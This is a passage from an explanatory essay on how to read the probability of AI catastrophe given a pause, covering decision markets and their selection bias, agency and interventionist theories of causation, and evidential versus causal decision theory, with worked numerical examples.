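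Hanson agrees that this price is biased too, but thinks decision-makers can avoid the problem by announcing when they will decide and using prices from just before then. He says they should also share what they know or let insiders trade, so that prices already include that information. If nobody knows when the decision will come, the market can offer "wait" as a third option at each possible decision time. In the coin example, flipping A now is worth 60 cents and flipping B now is worth 59 cents. Waiting to learn about B is worth 84 cents, because there is a 59% chance that B always lands heads, and if it doesn't, one can flip A. Waiting would therefore correctly have the highest price.

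Hanson's essay *Decision Selection Bias* also argues that the bias seldom reverses the market's advice. In its example, a company's stock has one value if the chief executive stays and another if he goes. The board knows both values and picks the higher one, while traders have only a rough idea of them. Market prices can then favour keeping a chief executive who should go, given what the traders know. In Hanson's diagrams, this happens for only a few of the possible relationships between the two values. But he assumes the board always makes the better choice, whereas governments in the alarm example often fail to pause when it would help. His diagrams therefore aren't much evidence that reversals would be rare for pauses.

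### Betting on tomorrow's price

In *Mantic Monday* (January 2026), Scott Alexander proposes a way to get an unbiased estimate before the information arrives. Conditional markets would run as usual, and in a second set of markets people would bet on what the first set's prices will be just before the decision.

In his example, there is a 25% chance that someone strikes oil before an election. Oil adds 5 percentage points to economic growth whoever wins, and it raises the Republicans' chance of winning from 50% to 90%. Democratic policies produce 3 points more growth than Republican ones. Ordinary conditional markets would show a Democratic advantage of only about 1.4 points, because a Republican victory is evidence that someone struck oil. But by the day before the election, everyone knows whether there is oil, and the markets show a 3-point gap either way. People who forecast those later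 prices therefore also get 3 points.

This is the adjustment formula in the form of a bet. In the alarm example, the price of catastrophe given a pause would be 30 cents on the eve of the decision in an alarmed world and 5 cents in a calm one. A trader who gives an alarm a 30% chance expects a price of 12.5 cents, which is the interventional figure. She doesn't have to name the confounders in advance, so the bet also avoids the thousands of markets that worried Anders_H.

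It fails if something relevant is still hidden on the eve of the decision. Alexander's own example is an economy that is improving before any statistics show it. Voters notice that they are better off and vote accordingly, so the election result is still evidence about the economy. Secret test results could likewise make a decision to pause evidence about the risk.

### Making some decisions at random

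Randomisation removes the bias more reliably. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows why, without it, traders may mislead a decision-maker even when there is no confounder. Suppose a manager will hire one of two developers, and the market gives A a 60% chance of finishing on time and B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. If she says so, the manager still hires B, A's market is cancelled, and she earns nothing for her correction. She does better by pretending that B is incompetent, so that the manager hires A and she gets paid for having improved A's forecast.

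Chen and colleagues prove that a market can strictly reward honesty about every option only if every option always has some chance of being chosen. They divide each payment by that chance. If the manager hires A with 10% probability, any payment for a forecast about A is multiplied by ten. The expected payment is the same however likely A is to be hired, so the expert gains nothing by influencing the choice.

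The drawback is that the manager must sometimes hire the worse developer. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making this very unlikely makes payments highly variable and increases the organiser's largest possible loss. The method suits low-stakes, repeated decisions. For example, *Replication Markets* (2020) describes a market on whether scientific results would hold up, in which each study could have a flat 5% chance of being checked and bets on the checked studies would pay 20 times as much.

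In a simpler version, the decision-maker rolls a 20-sided die. On a 20, a coin toss makes the decision and the bets count. On any other number, everyone gets their money back and the decision-maker does as she likes, which includes following the prices. The bets must count only after a 20. Suppose a coin toss decided 5% of pauses in the alarm example but all the bets counted. The prices would be 24.5 cents given a pause and 16.3 cents given none, hardly different from 25.9 and 16.1, because nearly every decision would still depend on fear.

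*No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes making the random decision only 0.1% of the time. Few traders would bother with a market that has a 99.9% chance of being cancelled, so the rewards would have to be about 1,000 times as large. An organiser who wanted to spend $10,000 on attracting traders would have to offer $10 million, though they would almost always get this back. The organiser could buy insurance, or run 1,000 markets at once and choose one at random to count. Traders could then use the same money in all of them.

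Hanson thinks it is easier to cancel a planned change at random than to make an unplanned one, so he suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the policies that would otherwise pass. A reader of his essay asked whether the bets would also have to be limited to the random rejections. They would, because ordinary rejections are still evidence about the risk. With that limit, traders in the alarm example would put the risk at 43.5% if a planned pause is randomly cancelled and 25.9% if it goes ahead. The 17.6-point difference is the true effect of a pause only in worlds that were already heading for one. It would be useful to a government that is about to pause, but it overstates the benefit of imposing a pause on all worlds, which is 9.5 points.

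A decision-maker who only wants to know which option is best may not need to choose at random. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) cites a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer on experts whose reports determine the decision. One can reward such experts for honestly stating the expected value of the action they recommend, but not for anything else. A legislator could therefore get honest advice to pause without learning how much a pause would reduce the risk, which she would need to know to weigh the benefit against the drawbacks.

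### Is futarchy parasitic?

In January 2026 a critic argued that Hanson's remedies fail because a market can produce its own confounder. In the critic's example, market prices determine whether a huge bronze bull is built in New York for half a billion dollars. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare, but traders may believe that such a waste would be approved only if the economy were strong. They would then estimate higher welfare given approval than given rejection, and the statue would be built. By the same logic, a useful bailout might be rejected because traders would see its approval as a sign of a coming crisis.

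Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, with welfare of 100 and 50, and that building the statue lowers welfare by 5. If the market approves the statue in 80% of good times and 20% of bad ones, expected welfare is 85 given approval and 60 given rejection. The critic calls this parasitic, since traders profit from betting on the state of the economy while the public pays for the statue.

The weak point is the 80% and 20%, because the critic assumes a link between approval and good times without showing how trading would produce it. If the statue always looked better than no statue, the market would always approve it, and approval would no longer be a sign of good times. The link survives only if the decision depends on something that some traders don't yet know when they set their prices. That is Hanson's sequence again, with the new information coming from other traders. The critic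 is still right that putting the market in charge is not enough to prevent the sequence. Traders hold back information until late, and markets are most useful when information is widely scattered. Hanson suggests paying more for information just before the decisive period, which might help, but he has called for laboratory experiments because theory can't settle how people would behave.

The critic also objects to random decisions. If only 1% of bets count but officials usually follow the prices, a bad contractor could bid up the price of its own proposal at little risk. The critic calculates that the contractor could commit about 160 times the value of the contract and still expect a profit. This is a serious problem for public contracts, although larger rewards for honest traders would attract people to bet against the contractor. But the critic goes too far in claiming that prices must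 become evidential again as soon as officials use them. If bets count only when the decision is made at random, what officials do the rest of the time doesn't change what an honest trader expects to win.

### Do markets follow evidential decision theory?

Several critics have said that futarchy implements evidential decision theory (EDT), which favours the act that would be the best news, instead of causal decision theory (CDT). In 2002, Hanson himself linked the bias to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a highly accurate predictor on which the two theories are usually thought to disagree.

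A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* doubts that the decision-theory labels fit these markets, because the two theories agree about most everyday choices, whereas ordinary and randomised decision markets can disagree about whether to fire a chief executive. The difference comes from what the traders and the decision-maker know. A legislator who has seen the alarm puts the risk at 30% given a pause and 50% given none, so either theory would have her pause if she only wants to avoid catastrophe. A market that closed before the alarm puts the risk at 26% given a pause and 16% given none, because its traders treat a pause as evidence of the alarm, which she has already seen. An EDT supporter can therefore reject the market's advice without abandoning EDT.

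Randomisation doesn't always make a market causal, either. The same commenter worked through Newcomb's problem with random decisions and found that the market matched CDT only if the predictor couldn't foresee the coin toss.

### A market on catastrophe given a pause

Suppose two markets open today on whether AI will cause a catastrophe by the end of 2050, one conditional on a pause beginning by 2030 and the other on no pause by then. Traders would set prices years before any decision, alarming evidence might appear in the meantime, and governments would respond to it. Hanson warns about this order of events.

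Letting insiders trade would help with secrets that already exist, such as an AI company's private test results, but nobody can trade today on an accident that will happen in 2029. Prices from just before a vote in Congress would be much better, and Alexander's second set of markets could forecast them now. However, a pause may come without warning, since a frightened company can stop within hours. If nothing alarming had happened, traders would also expect the "given a pause" market to be cancelled, so they would have little reason to correct its price.

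Offering "wait" as an option would match governments' real choices, because each month they can pause, rule out a pause or put off the decision. The price of catastrophe given "wait" would include both the chance of a useful pause later and the chance of waiting too long. A government could use that price to decide what to do this month, but not to measure the effect of a pause.

No government is likely to accept even a 0.1% chance of deciding at random whether to pause, just to get better market prices. It would also be impossible to run 1,000 such markets at once, because there is only one world to pause.

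For elections, Hanson has suggested counting the bets only if the vote is almost tied. A similar market on a pause bill could count them only if the bill passes or fails in the Senate by one or two votes. Alarm about AI should be similar whether the bill narrowly passes or narrowly fails, so comparing the two cases would be much fairer. But a close result can have effects of its own, as Dynomight cautions about elections. Companies might resist a pause that passed by one vote, or expect the next Congress to repeal it.

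The long wait for a result is another problem. If stakes earn no interest and savings accounts pay 4%, a contract certain to pay $1 at the end of 2050 is worth about 39 cents today. Traders who think a price is wrong by a few cents would do better to leave their money in the bank, especially if the market will probably be cancelled.

Betting markets also can't measure the risk if the catastrophe is human extinction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless, because nobody will be alive to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives after a pause doesn't work either if traders care about money only in worlds where they are alive. In every such world, a trader either wins the dollar or, if there was no pause, gets her stake back. Ignoring interest, she will therefore pay almost a dollar whether she puts the risk of extinction at 1% or 50%. The price would imply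 a risk close to zero with or without a pause, so it would be useless on either reading.

Pessimists can get around this by taking the money first. On the day a pause begins, an optimist could pay a pessimist $100, and the pessimist would repay a larger sum in 2050 if humanity survived. The repayment would depend on the risk each expected, but also on interest rates and on whether the optimist trusted the pessimist to pay. The bet would still be evidential, because it would start only if a pause happened.

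"Self-resolving" markets are meant for outcomes nobody can verify, and they reward traders by comparing their forecasts with other traders' forecasts. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets encourage honesty only if traders have a common prior, meaning that they would agree if they all had the same information. A common prior looks doubtful for AI, since the superforecasters and worried experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave estimates of extinction risk that differed by a factor of more than 60.

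Traders could more easily bet on something smaller and sooner, such as the number of serious AI accidents in the year after a Senate vote. They could collect their winnings, and prices from the hour before the vote would be largely free of the bias. But a pause might prevent accidents for a year without making extinction any less likely, so a legislator would still have to judge how accidents and extinction risk are connected.

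## Is causation itself defined by what an agent can bring about?

Pearl's method starts from facts about what causes what and works out what an action would achieve. Some philosophers think causation should instead be explained in terms of action. On their agency theory, "A causes B" means roughly that bringing about A would be an effective way for someone to bring about B. If they are right, the interventional reading of "the risk given a pause" doesn't depend on a prior notion of cause, because our notion of cause comes from our experience of intervening.

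### From recipes to agent probabilities

In 1955 the philosopher Douglas Gasking compared causal claims to recipes. Iron glows whenever it is hot enough, and the heat and the glow occur together, so their timing can't show which causes which. Gasking argued that we say the heat causes the glow because we have a general technique for making things hot but none for making things glow. When we use the heating technique on iron, the iron also glows. In 1971 Georg Henrik von Wright likewise took manipulation as basic and tried to define causation in terms of it.

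Ramsey's 1929 manuscript *General Propositions and Causality* describes how the world looks to someone making a decision. It distinguishes the past as what we can know about without knowing our present intentions. Ramsey called his present action "an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". The philosopher Huw Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, takes this to mean that people treat their own free acts as evidence only of the acts' effects.

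Price had worked on the theory in "Agency and Probabilistic Causality" (1991), and then with Peter Menzies in "Causation as a Secondary Quality" (1993). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out their definition. A causes a distinct event B just in case a free agent could effectively bring about B by bringing about A. Menzies and Price measure effectiveness with "agent probabilities". These are conditional on A, but the agent assesses them from her own point of view, supposing that A comes about from scratch as her free act. Bringing about A is an effective means to B if it makes B more likely on this measure:

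P_agent(B | A) > P_agent(B | not A)

By this test a barometer's needle doesn't cause storms, since freely pushing it down doesn't make one more likely.

A legislator deciding whether to pause AI development supposes that the pause would begin with her and have no earlier history. An alarm therefore can't have led to it, so the chance of an alarm stays at 30%. Her agent probabilities of catastrophe are then the interventional figures from the alarm example, 12.5% with a pause and 22% without one. As in Huber's account of intervening, she gets them by ordinary conditioning, because she conditions on her own part in the pause as well as on the pause itself.

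### Why her own choice isn't news to her

Legislators in the alarm example pause far more often after an alarm than without one, so this legislator needs a reason to think she is an exception.

One possible reason is that a legislator can observe her own motives. Suppose alarms influence legislators only by making them uneasy. After an alarm, 90% of legislators feel uneasy, compared with 7.5% without one. Two-thirds of uneasy legislators pause, and those who aren't uneasy never do, so a pause still has a 60% chance after an alarm and a 5% chance without one. A legislator who notices her unease should raise her probability of an alarm to 84%. Her decision then gives her no further evidence about the alarm, so pausing no longer looks harmful. On either reading, her risk is 25.9% if she pauses and 43.5% if she doesn't.

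Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the feeling might be as slight as a tickle. David Lewis, a leading defender of causal decision theory, accepted that it works for fully rational people, who know their own minds, but he thought a decision theory should also apply to people who don't.

Price prefers a more general argument. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who rejects it, summed it up as "deliberation crowds out prediction". While the legislator is deciding, she can't treat her choice as tied to something she could find out beforehand. If somebody told her she was bound to pause after an alarm and not to pause otherwise, she could check for an alarm and then do the opposite.

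This argument is convincing for public alarms. It is weaker for an alarm that a company has kept secret, because she can't check for one. A secret alarm might still influence her without her noticing, for instance through how a well-informed adviser presents the options.

### Causal belief as expert advice

In his 2011 paper, Price turns the agency theory into an account of what causal beliefs are for. He borrows the view that we should treat chance like an expert's advice on how confident to be. For example, someone who learns only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will. He proposes that causal beliefs are similar advice about conditional probabilities. Outcome B depends causally on act A if an expert, reasoning from the position of someone deciding whether to do A, would think that A changes the probability of B.

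On this account, causal knowledge is a convenient form of evidential knowledge. Price compares it to a programming language such as C++, which most people find easier to use than machine code. A legislator who knows that alarms cause pauses, and not the reverse, doesn't have to work out which correlations to ignore each time she makes a decision.

To show which correlations an agent should ignore, Price imagines that chance decides what she does. If we assigned legislators at random to pause or not to pause, pauses would be no more common after alarms. So a legislator who reasons that the risk is 25.9% given a pause and 16.1% without one, and decides not to pause, has misjudged her evidence. Price would call this a mistaken inference rather than a mistaken decision. His example is a gene that makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. For someone deciding whether to smoke,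 refusing a cigarette is no evidence that she lacks the gene.

The test also covers secret alarms, but it allows causes to come after their effects. If alarms went with pauses even when a coin toss decided whether to pause, Price would be willing to say that pausing causes alarms, including alarms that came before the pause. He allows people to keep a more familiar notion of causation, provided they accept that in such cases a rational choice follows the evidence and not the causes. Nobody has reason to expect pauses and alarms to be linked this way, although a very reliable predictor creates a similar link in Newcomb's problem.

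### Is the definition circular?

"Bringing about" looks like another phrase for "causing", which would make the agency theory circular. Menzies and Price reply by comparing causation to colour. We can explain "red" as "looks red to normal people in normal light", because children learn what looking red is from examples such as tomatoes. Similarly, everyone knows from early childhood what it is to achieve one thing by doing another, and can recognise such cases before having any concept of a cause.

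Price (2014), in *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, gives a simpler reply. He no longer wants to define causation, only to explain how creatures like us came to think and talk about it. Such an explanation can mention causes without circularity. It requires that our ancestors were agents, but not that they thought of themselves as agents. Because it answers a different question, however, it doesn't explain what it takes for a pause to cause something.

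A more important objection for pauses is that a free act can still depend on evidence. James Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and then freely sets a barometer's needle to match. The needle still predicts storms, even though she chose where to set it. A legislature acts just as freely when it votes for a pause because it has seen an alarm.

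A free act can also affect the outcome without going through the supposed cause. In another of Woodward's examples, an experimenter gives patients a pill containing an inert drug, and they recover because they were given a pill. Recovery is correlated with taking the drug, even when the experimenter freely chooses who takes it, but the drug doesn't cause the recovery.

Price accepts both the objection and the need for a more careful notion of intervention. He compares our judgements about our own actions to first impressions of colour, which are usually right but we learn to correct in unusual lighting. But making those corrections requires causal knowledge of what influenced an act and what else it affects, so the definition can't rely on "free act" alone. To get 12.5%, the legislator has to assume that nothing connected her decision to the alarm, which is a stronger assumption than that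 nobody forced her.

### Earthquakes and sunsets

Friction between continental plates caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989, although nobody can move a continental plate. Menzies and Price say that we can call the friction a cause because seismologists can manipulate small models that resemble the real plates in the essential respects.

Woodward objects that small models often fail to scale up, because processes that hardly matter in the model can dominate at full size. Knowing that a model resembles the tectonic plates in the relevant respects requires already knowing that the same causes operate in both. Similarly, we can't generalise from OpenAI's halts in 2026 to a worldwide pause without knowing how competition affects the result.

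Price replies that Woodward also has to extend the notion of cause, since he believes in causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene. An agency theorist can use whatever principles justify that extension. This seems a fair reply to Woodward, who doesn't claim to define causation in non-causal terms, but it is less help to the original 1993 theory, which was meant to give such a definition.

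If causes are means for agents, one might also worry that nothing caused anything before agents existed. Menzies and Price answer that sunsets were red before anyone saw them, because we apply our own standard of redness to the past, and we can do the same with causes. Woodward says that a relationship we could exploit would exist even if we didn't exist, and that thinking otherwise credits people with god-like powers. Both sides can therefore say that AI might cause a catastrophe in a world where nobody had the power to stop it.

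Price still thinks causation depends on us in a subtler way. He compares "cause" to "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but people across the border call us foreigners. Agents who experienced time in the opposite direction would likewise call our effects causes. This is irrelevant to AI policy, since everyone who might impose a pause experiences time in the same direction.

But he and Woodward agree that causal judgments depend in a more ordinary way on which possibilities we take seriously. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, we don't blame a stranger in a distant city who could have brought some, because we don't regard that as a serious possibility. Similarly, people who think a pause was never politically possible may refuse to count the lack of one among the causes of a catastrophe, even if they agree that a pause would have prevented it.

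### Interventions without agents

Woodward keeps the link between causation and manipulation but drops the agent. In his theory, interventionism, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. Whether something counts as an intervention depends only on its own causes and effects. It must meet four conditions:

| An intervention on X, with respect to Y | If X is a pause and Y is a catastrophe |
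|---|---|
| It is the only cause of X | Alarms no longer have any influence on whether there is a pause |
| It doesn't affect Y except through X | Imposing the pause doesn't also change the risk some other way, such as by bankrupting careless companies |
| Nothing that causes it also affects Y by a route that avoids X | No private test result prompted it |
| It leaves other causes of Y unchanged, except those on the path through X | Alignment is as difficult as it was before |

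An event can meet these conditions without anyone intending it. For example, if a bill to impose a pause would have tied in the Senate but fails because one of its supporters has the flu, the flu comes close to being an intervention.

The conditions are themselves causal, so Woodward can't reduce causation to something simpler and doesn't try to. But one can check them without knowing whether X causes Y, which avoids the worst kind of circularity. To work out what a pause achieved, a historian could use what she knew about why it happened.

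Pearl requires less, since he takes the mechanisms in the graph as given and doesn't specify how anyone would impose the pause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view that an intervention must be possible in some sense. That sense can't be very strict, because the moon's gravity causes the tides even though perhaps nothing could move the moon without also disturbing the tides in some other way. Woodward thinks the causal claim is still sound, because we can use Newton's physics to calculate what would happen if only the moon's pull changed.

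A worldwide pause would be easier to bring about than a change in the moon's orbit, but its effects are much harder to calculate because no theory of AI development is as reliable as Newton's theory of gravity. P(doom | do(pause)) can have a clear meaning, but any number people give for it is largely a matter of judgement.

### A pause that nobody can impose alone

An American legislator can't impose a worldwide pause. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 22% if neither the United States nor China pauses, 24% if only the United States does, and 8% if both do. If the United States pauses, there is a 40% chance that China will follow. If she imposes an American pause, the risk is:

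0.40 × 0.08 + 0.60 × 0.24 = 0.176

The risk if both countries pause is only 8%, but she has no option that would guarantee this.

Pearl and Woodward have no difficulty with the 8% figure, because they can suppose that both countries pause and ask what would follow, even if nobody has the power to make both do so. An agency theorist has to find or imagine an agent who could, and the obvious candidate is the two governments acting together. Price describes a person who is deliberating as dividing the world into matters that are up to her and matters that she must take as they come. China's decision isn't up to the American legislator, so she can only estimate how likely it is to follow hers. If the two governments choose jointly, China's decision is part of the choice. Both figures are therefore agent probabilities, 17.6% for the legislator and 8% for the two governments together. Asking whose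 choice is being considered helps to prevent the mistake of recommending an American pause on the basis of the 8% figure.

Even an American pause would depend on many people. A legislator has one vote, which changes the result only if the others are tied. Suppose that, in the alarm example, a tie is four times as likely after an alarm as without one. When the others are tied, the chance of an alarm is then 63%, and a pause would lower the risk by 14.5 percentage points, compared with 9.5 overall. So her colleagues' votes are evidence to her about whether there was an alarm, even if each of them felt free in voting and her own vote may not be evidence to her.

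There may be a limit to how much a causal model can include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Pearl's remark that in a model of the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene. Some philosophers disagree. A model that included every government, company and voter would come closer to this limit than a model of one patient. But forecasters can stay well short of it by leaving out something that could change the decision, such as the senator's flu.

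### What a bystander can ask

Most people who estimate the risk given a pause will never vote on one, so on the agency theory it isn't obvious what do(pause) means to them. Menzies and Price mention Michael Dummett's example of intelligent trees, which can think but can't act. Price believes that creatures without agency would have no concept of causation. If he is right, such trees could understand only P(doom | pause), and they would need no other reading because they can't act.

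A human bystander is in a better position, because she has made plenty of choices about other things. Woodward describes three levels of understanding. Agents at the first level grasp only that their own acts have regular results. Those at the second also realise that the same relationship can hold when somebody else acts, and those at the third realise that it can hold in nature when nobody acts. An ordinary adult has reached the third level, so she can ask what a pause would do even though she can never impose one, just as she can ask what would happen if the moon were closer.

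She should imagine the choice being made by somebody who has only the information that she has. If she imagines the actual government deciding, she may slip back into the evidential reading, because officials may know about alarms that she doesn't.

A legislator who knows of no alarm and imposes a pause for unrelated reasons can correctly put the risk at 12.5%, while a bystander who hears only that there is a pause should say 25.9%. If the legislator explains why she acted and the bystander believes her, the bystander's figure should fall to 12.5% too.

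### Does the policy depend on the theory?

In the alarm example, the three theories give the same numbers, 12.5% for imposing a pause and 22% for preventing one, as long as the agency theorist's free act is independent of the alarm. Their numbers differ only in unusual cases, such as when a correlation persists even if the decision is made by coin flip, and there is no sign that pauses are such a case.

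Other disputes about causation are no more likely to change the policy. On Woodward's theory, a gardener who forgets to water a plant causes its death, so failing to pause could cause a catastrophe. On some rival theories, omissions like these can't be causes, because a cause must transmit something physical, such as energy, to its effect. But a legislator who accepted one of those theories would still want to know how likely a catastrophe was if she didn't act.

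None of the theories provides a causal graph either, so legislators who agree on what causation is could still disagree about whether a pause would let careless developers take the lead.

The choice of theory could matter more for the mistakes it encourages. A legislator who reads the interventional figure as "the risk if I freely choose to pause" may assume that feeling free is enough, even though her unease, her advisers or her party's private briefing has already linked her choice to the danger. Woodward's conditions are a better guide for her because applying them means considering what led to the pause and what else it would change.

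## Which reading should decide between policies?

A legislator choosing between policies should compare the interventional figures. In the alarm example, the evidential risk of catastrophe is 25.9% given a pause and 16.1% given none, so a legislator who relied on those figures would vote against the pause. But her vote would not affect the alarm, which is why a pause is evidence of higher risk. She would be like a patient who refuses a drug because people who take it die more often, when they take it only because they are very ill.

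Some philosophers nevertheless think that rational choices should rest on evidential probabilities. Their arguments show when the two readings lead to different decisions.

### Two formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both rank acts by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, but they differ over which probabilities to use. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two formulas so that only one term differs:

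EDT: Σ_K P(K | A) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

CDT: Σ_K P(K) × Σ_C P(C | K, A) × u(K, C, A)

Here A is the act, K is everything the act can't influence, C is everything it can, and u is the value of the result. For the legislator, K is whether there has been an alarm and C is whether there is a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe has value −100 and any other outcome has value 0. On EDT, a pause scores −25.9 and no pause scores −16.1. On CDT, a pause scores −12.5 and no pause scores −22. The CDT formula is the adjustment formula with each outcome weighted by its value.

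The theories conflict in Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) uses a version in which the predictor is right 90% of the time. On EDT, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. Supporters of CDT reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't, and that taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way.

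The decision to pause is more like the smoking lesion problem. In this version of Price's smoking example, a genetic lesion makes both smoking and cancer more likely, but smoking itself is harmless. A naive follower of EDT would give up smoking because smokers get cancer more often, even though quitting wouldn't change whether she had the lesion. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that statisticians would call this confounding. The lesion corresponds to the alarm, and smoking to the pause.

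Newcomb's predictor tries to foresee the choice itself, however the chooser arrives at it. A lesion influences the choice to smoke only through something like a craving, and an alarm influences a legislature only by worrying people. So someone can consistently take just one box in Newcomb's problem and still think that a correlation is a bad reason to give up smoking or vote against a pause.

### Which theory gets better results?

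A popular argument for EDT, which Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have developed, is that its followers end up richer. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box leave with more money on average, and everyone can see this in advance. So followers of CDT knowingly choose the option that does worse.

The same reasoning seems to count against pausing, because worlds without a pause have a lower risk on average. Supporters of CDT reply that this compares the wrong groups. Among people whose opaque box is full, those who take both boxes leave with more, and the same is true among people whose opaque box is empty. Similarly, a pause lowers the risk in both alarmed and calm worlds. This reply is more convincing for pauses, because a legislator can often find out whether there has been an alarm, while Newcomb's chooser can't find out whether the box is full.

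Sjölander suggests comparing the theories by how well people would do on average if a policy-maker could get everyone to follow one of them, perhaps through education. Sjölander proves that CDT does at least as well as EDT by this standard if people have correct beliefs about the probabilities their theory uses, and if the theory affects their results only through the acts it leads them to choose. In the alarm example, legislators who always followed the naive evidential figures would never pause, leaving the risk at 22%, while those who followed CDT would always pause, and the risk would be 12.5%.

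Newcomb's problem can violate the second condition, because a predictor who can tell which theory someone follows will fill the box accordingly. With prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, CDT does better only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects them to take both boxes by less than 0.1 percentage points. So EDT would be the better theory to teach even if the predictor were only slightly perceptive. In the alarm example, by contrast, governments gain nothing from being the sort that don't pause.

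### The tickle defence

Many supporters of EDT would vote for the pause too. They can appeal to the tickle defence, which applied to the legislator who noticed her own unease. Ellery Eells, who developed it in the early 1980s, argued that a common cause such as a lesion can affect a rational person's choice only through her beliefs and desires.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the steps. Let T be a full description of the smoker's beliefs and desires. If the lesion affects smoking only through T, then:

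P(smoke | T, lesion) = P(smoke | T, no lesion)

Someone who knows T therefore learns nothing about the lesion from the fact that she smokes, and so nothing about cancer:

P(cancer | T, smoke) = P(cancer | T)

EDT then gives the same advice as CDT, which is to smoke if you enjoy it. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, observes that conditioning on the tickle amounts to adjusting for a confounder, because it lies on the path between the gene and smoking.

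If the alarm is public, the legislator doesn't need to examine her feelings. Once she has seen the alarm, she compares 30% with 50% on either reading.

It is less obvious how people come to know their own minds well enough for the defence to work in every case. Brian Skyrms modelled someone who thinks through Newcomb's problem in small steps. At each step she becomes more confident that she will choose whichever option currently looks better on EDT. As she becomes surer of her choice, making it would give her less new evidence about the prediction. Skyrms found that she can get stuck almost, but not completely, certain that she will take one box, and EDT and CDT would then still disagree.

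Huttegger changes one of Skyrms's assumptions by having the chooser keep examining her own inclinations even when the two options look equally good. The correlation between her choice and the prediction therefore keeps shrinking, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes, as CDT recommends. This result holds for someone who "acts with integrity", meaning that her choice depends only on her beliefs, her values and a decision rule she accepts. It can fail if something else influences her choice.

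An adviser who slants the options because of a secret alarm could be such an influence. The legislator's vote for a pause might then be evidence of an alarm, however carefully she had thought about it, and EDT could imply that she should vote against the pause. CDT's answer seems better, because voting against the pause wouldn't remove the alarm. If she suspects the adviser is hiding something, she should be more worried about AI whichever way she votes.

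Khan shows that Huttegger's method doesn't reconcile EDT and CDT in every kind of problem. In Death in Damascus, a traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has probably predicted where she will be. Each option looks worse as soon as she leans towards it. If fleeing has a small cost, a simple EDT calculation favours staying, while one version of CDT has her flee with probability 0.474. Huttegger's method doesn't give that answer without further assumptions. Deciding on a pause would be like this only if an opponent could predict the decision and punish either choice.

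### Treating the choice as an intervention

Glymour and Meek distinguish between an event and an action that brings it about, which offers another way to reconcile the theories. Everyone can use the EDT formula, as long as people who see themselves as intervening condition on the intervention. Two legislators who get different answers then disagree about whether their choice is independent of the alarm, not about what makes a choice rational.

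Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, finds two gaps in this proposal. One appears when people have evidence about the effects of their choice. Suppose an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Underweight babies do better if the cause is smoking than if it is a genetic condition. If the woman freely takes up smoking, that is evidence against the genetic condition, because smoking would also explain the low weight. The EDT formula can therefore favour smoking, although smoking can't change the baby's genes. Legislators don't have this kind of foreknowledge, so the gap probably matters little for pauses.

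The other gap is more realistic, because it needs only uncertainty about how the world works. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, gives an example in which someone is equally confident in two hypotheses. On the first, an intervention and a particular outcome each have a 90% chance of happening. On the second, each has a 10% chance. Neither hypothesis links the intervention to the outcome. But if she learns that the intervention has happened, she should become 90% confident in the first hypothesis, and the probability of the outcome rises from 50% to:

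0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

So even an intervention can provide evidence. If a legislator doesn't know how readily her society imposes pauses, or how dangerous its AI is, she might learn something about both by imposing one.

Schwarz works out what the act would achieve on each hypothesis, then averages the results using the agent's present confidence in the hypotheses. In this example the answer is 50% whether or not she intervenes. This is the CDT formula again, with K now including hypotheses about what causes what. Stern instead tries to rescue Glymour and Meek's proposal by assuming that every option has an equal chance just before a genuine choice. That assumption is hard to believe of legislators, whose votes are often easy to predict.

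### Leaving things alone

A legislator may also have the option of doing nothing. In the alarm example, this leaves the risk at 18.2%, because governments and companies will respond to any alarm as they would have anyway. Preventing a pause, by contrast, raises the risk to 22%.

Vassend argues that EDT can't properly represent the option of doing nothing. Suppose your computer freezes about once every three weeks, so you are roughly two-thirds confident that it will work all next week. You don't know how to repair it, so trying would make it worse, while leaving it alone would change nothing. It seems that your confidence should still be two-thirds if you leave it alone, and lower if you try to repair it. But your overall confidence must be an average of your confidence given each thing you might do. So if you might try to repair the computer, your confidence given that you leave it alone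 must be higher than two-thirds.

A supporter of EDT can accept this, since leaving the computer alone is still the best option. Vassend objects that you could no longer base your overall confidence on the computer's past record, because your confidence would also have to reflect the chance that you try to repair it. This seems more like an inconvenience than a reason to reject EDT's advice. But the same issue matters to a legislator who treats a published P(doom) as the risk of doing nothing, because the forecaster may have allowed for the chance that she will act.

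### Managing the news

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they don't think Newcomb's problem proves it, because other decision theories also favour taking one box for reasons unrelated to good news, so they offer a new case.

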